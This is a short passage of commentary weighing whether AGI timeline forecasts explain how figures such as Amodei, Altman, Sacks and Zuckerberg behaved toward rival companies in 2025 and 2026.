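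Too much happened at once for a comparison of two years to isolate the effect of forecasts. The forecasts and the behaviour also come mostly from different people. Forecasters whose dates are on record, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, mostly didn't make political donations or attack other companies. Many of the people who did, including Sacks and Zuckerberg, have published no series of dates to compare with their behaviour. Amodei is an exception. His date moved later during 2025, and in 2026 he both insulted OpenAI and proposed working with it.

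The comparison is evidence against the strong claim that shorter forecasts always push rivals further apart, but it is much weaker evidence against a milder version. Amodei and Altman might have got on even better if both had thought AGI was thirty years away, though they would then probably have had no slowdown to discuss.
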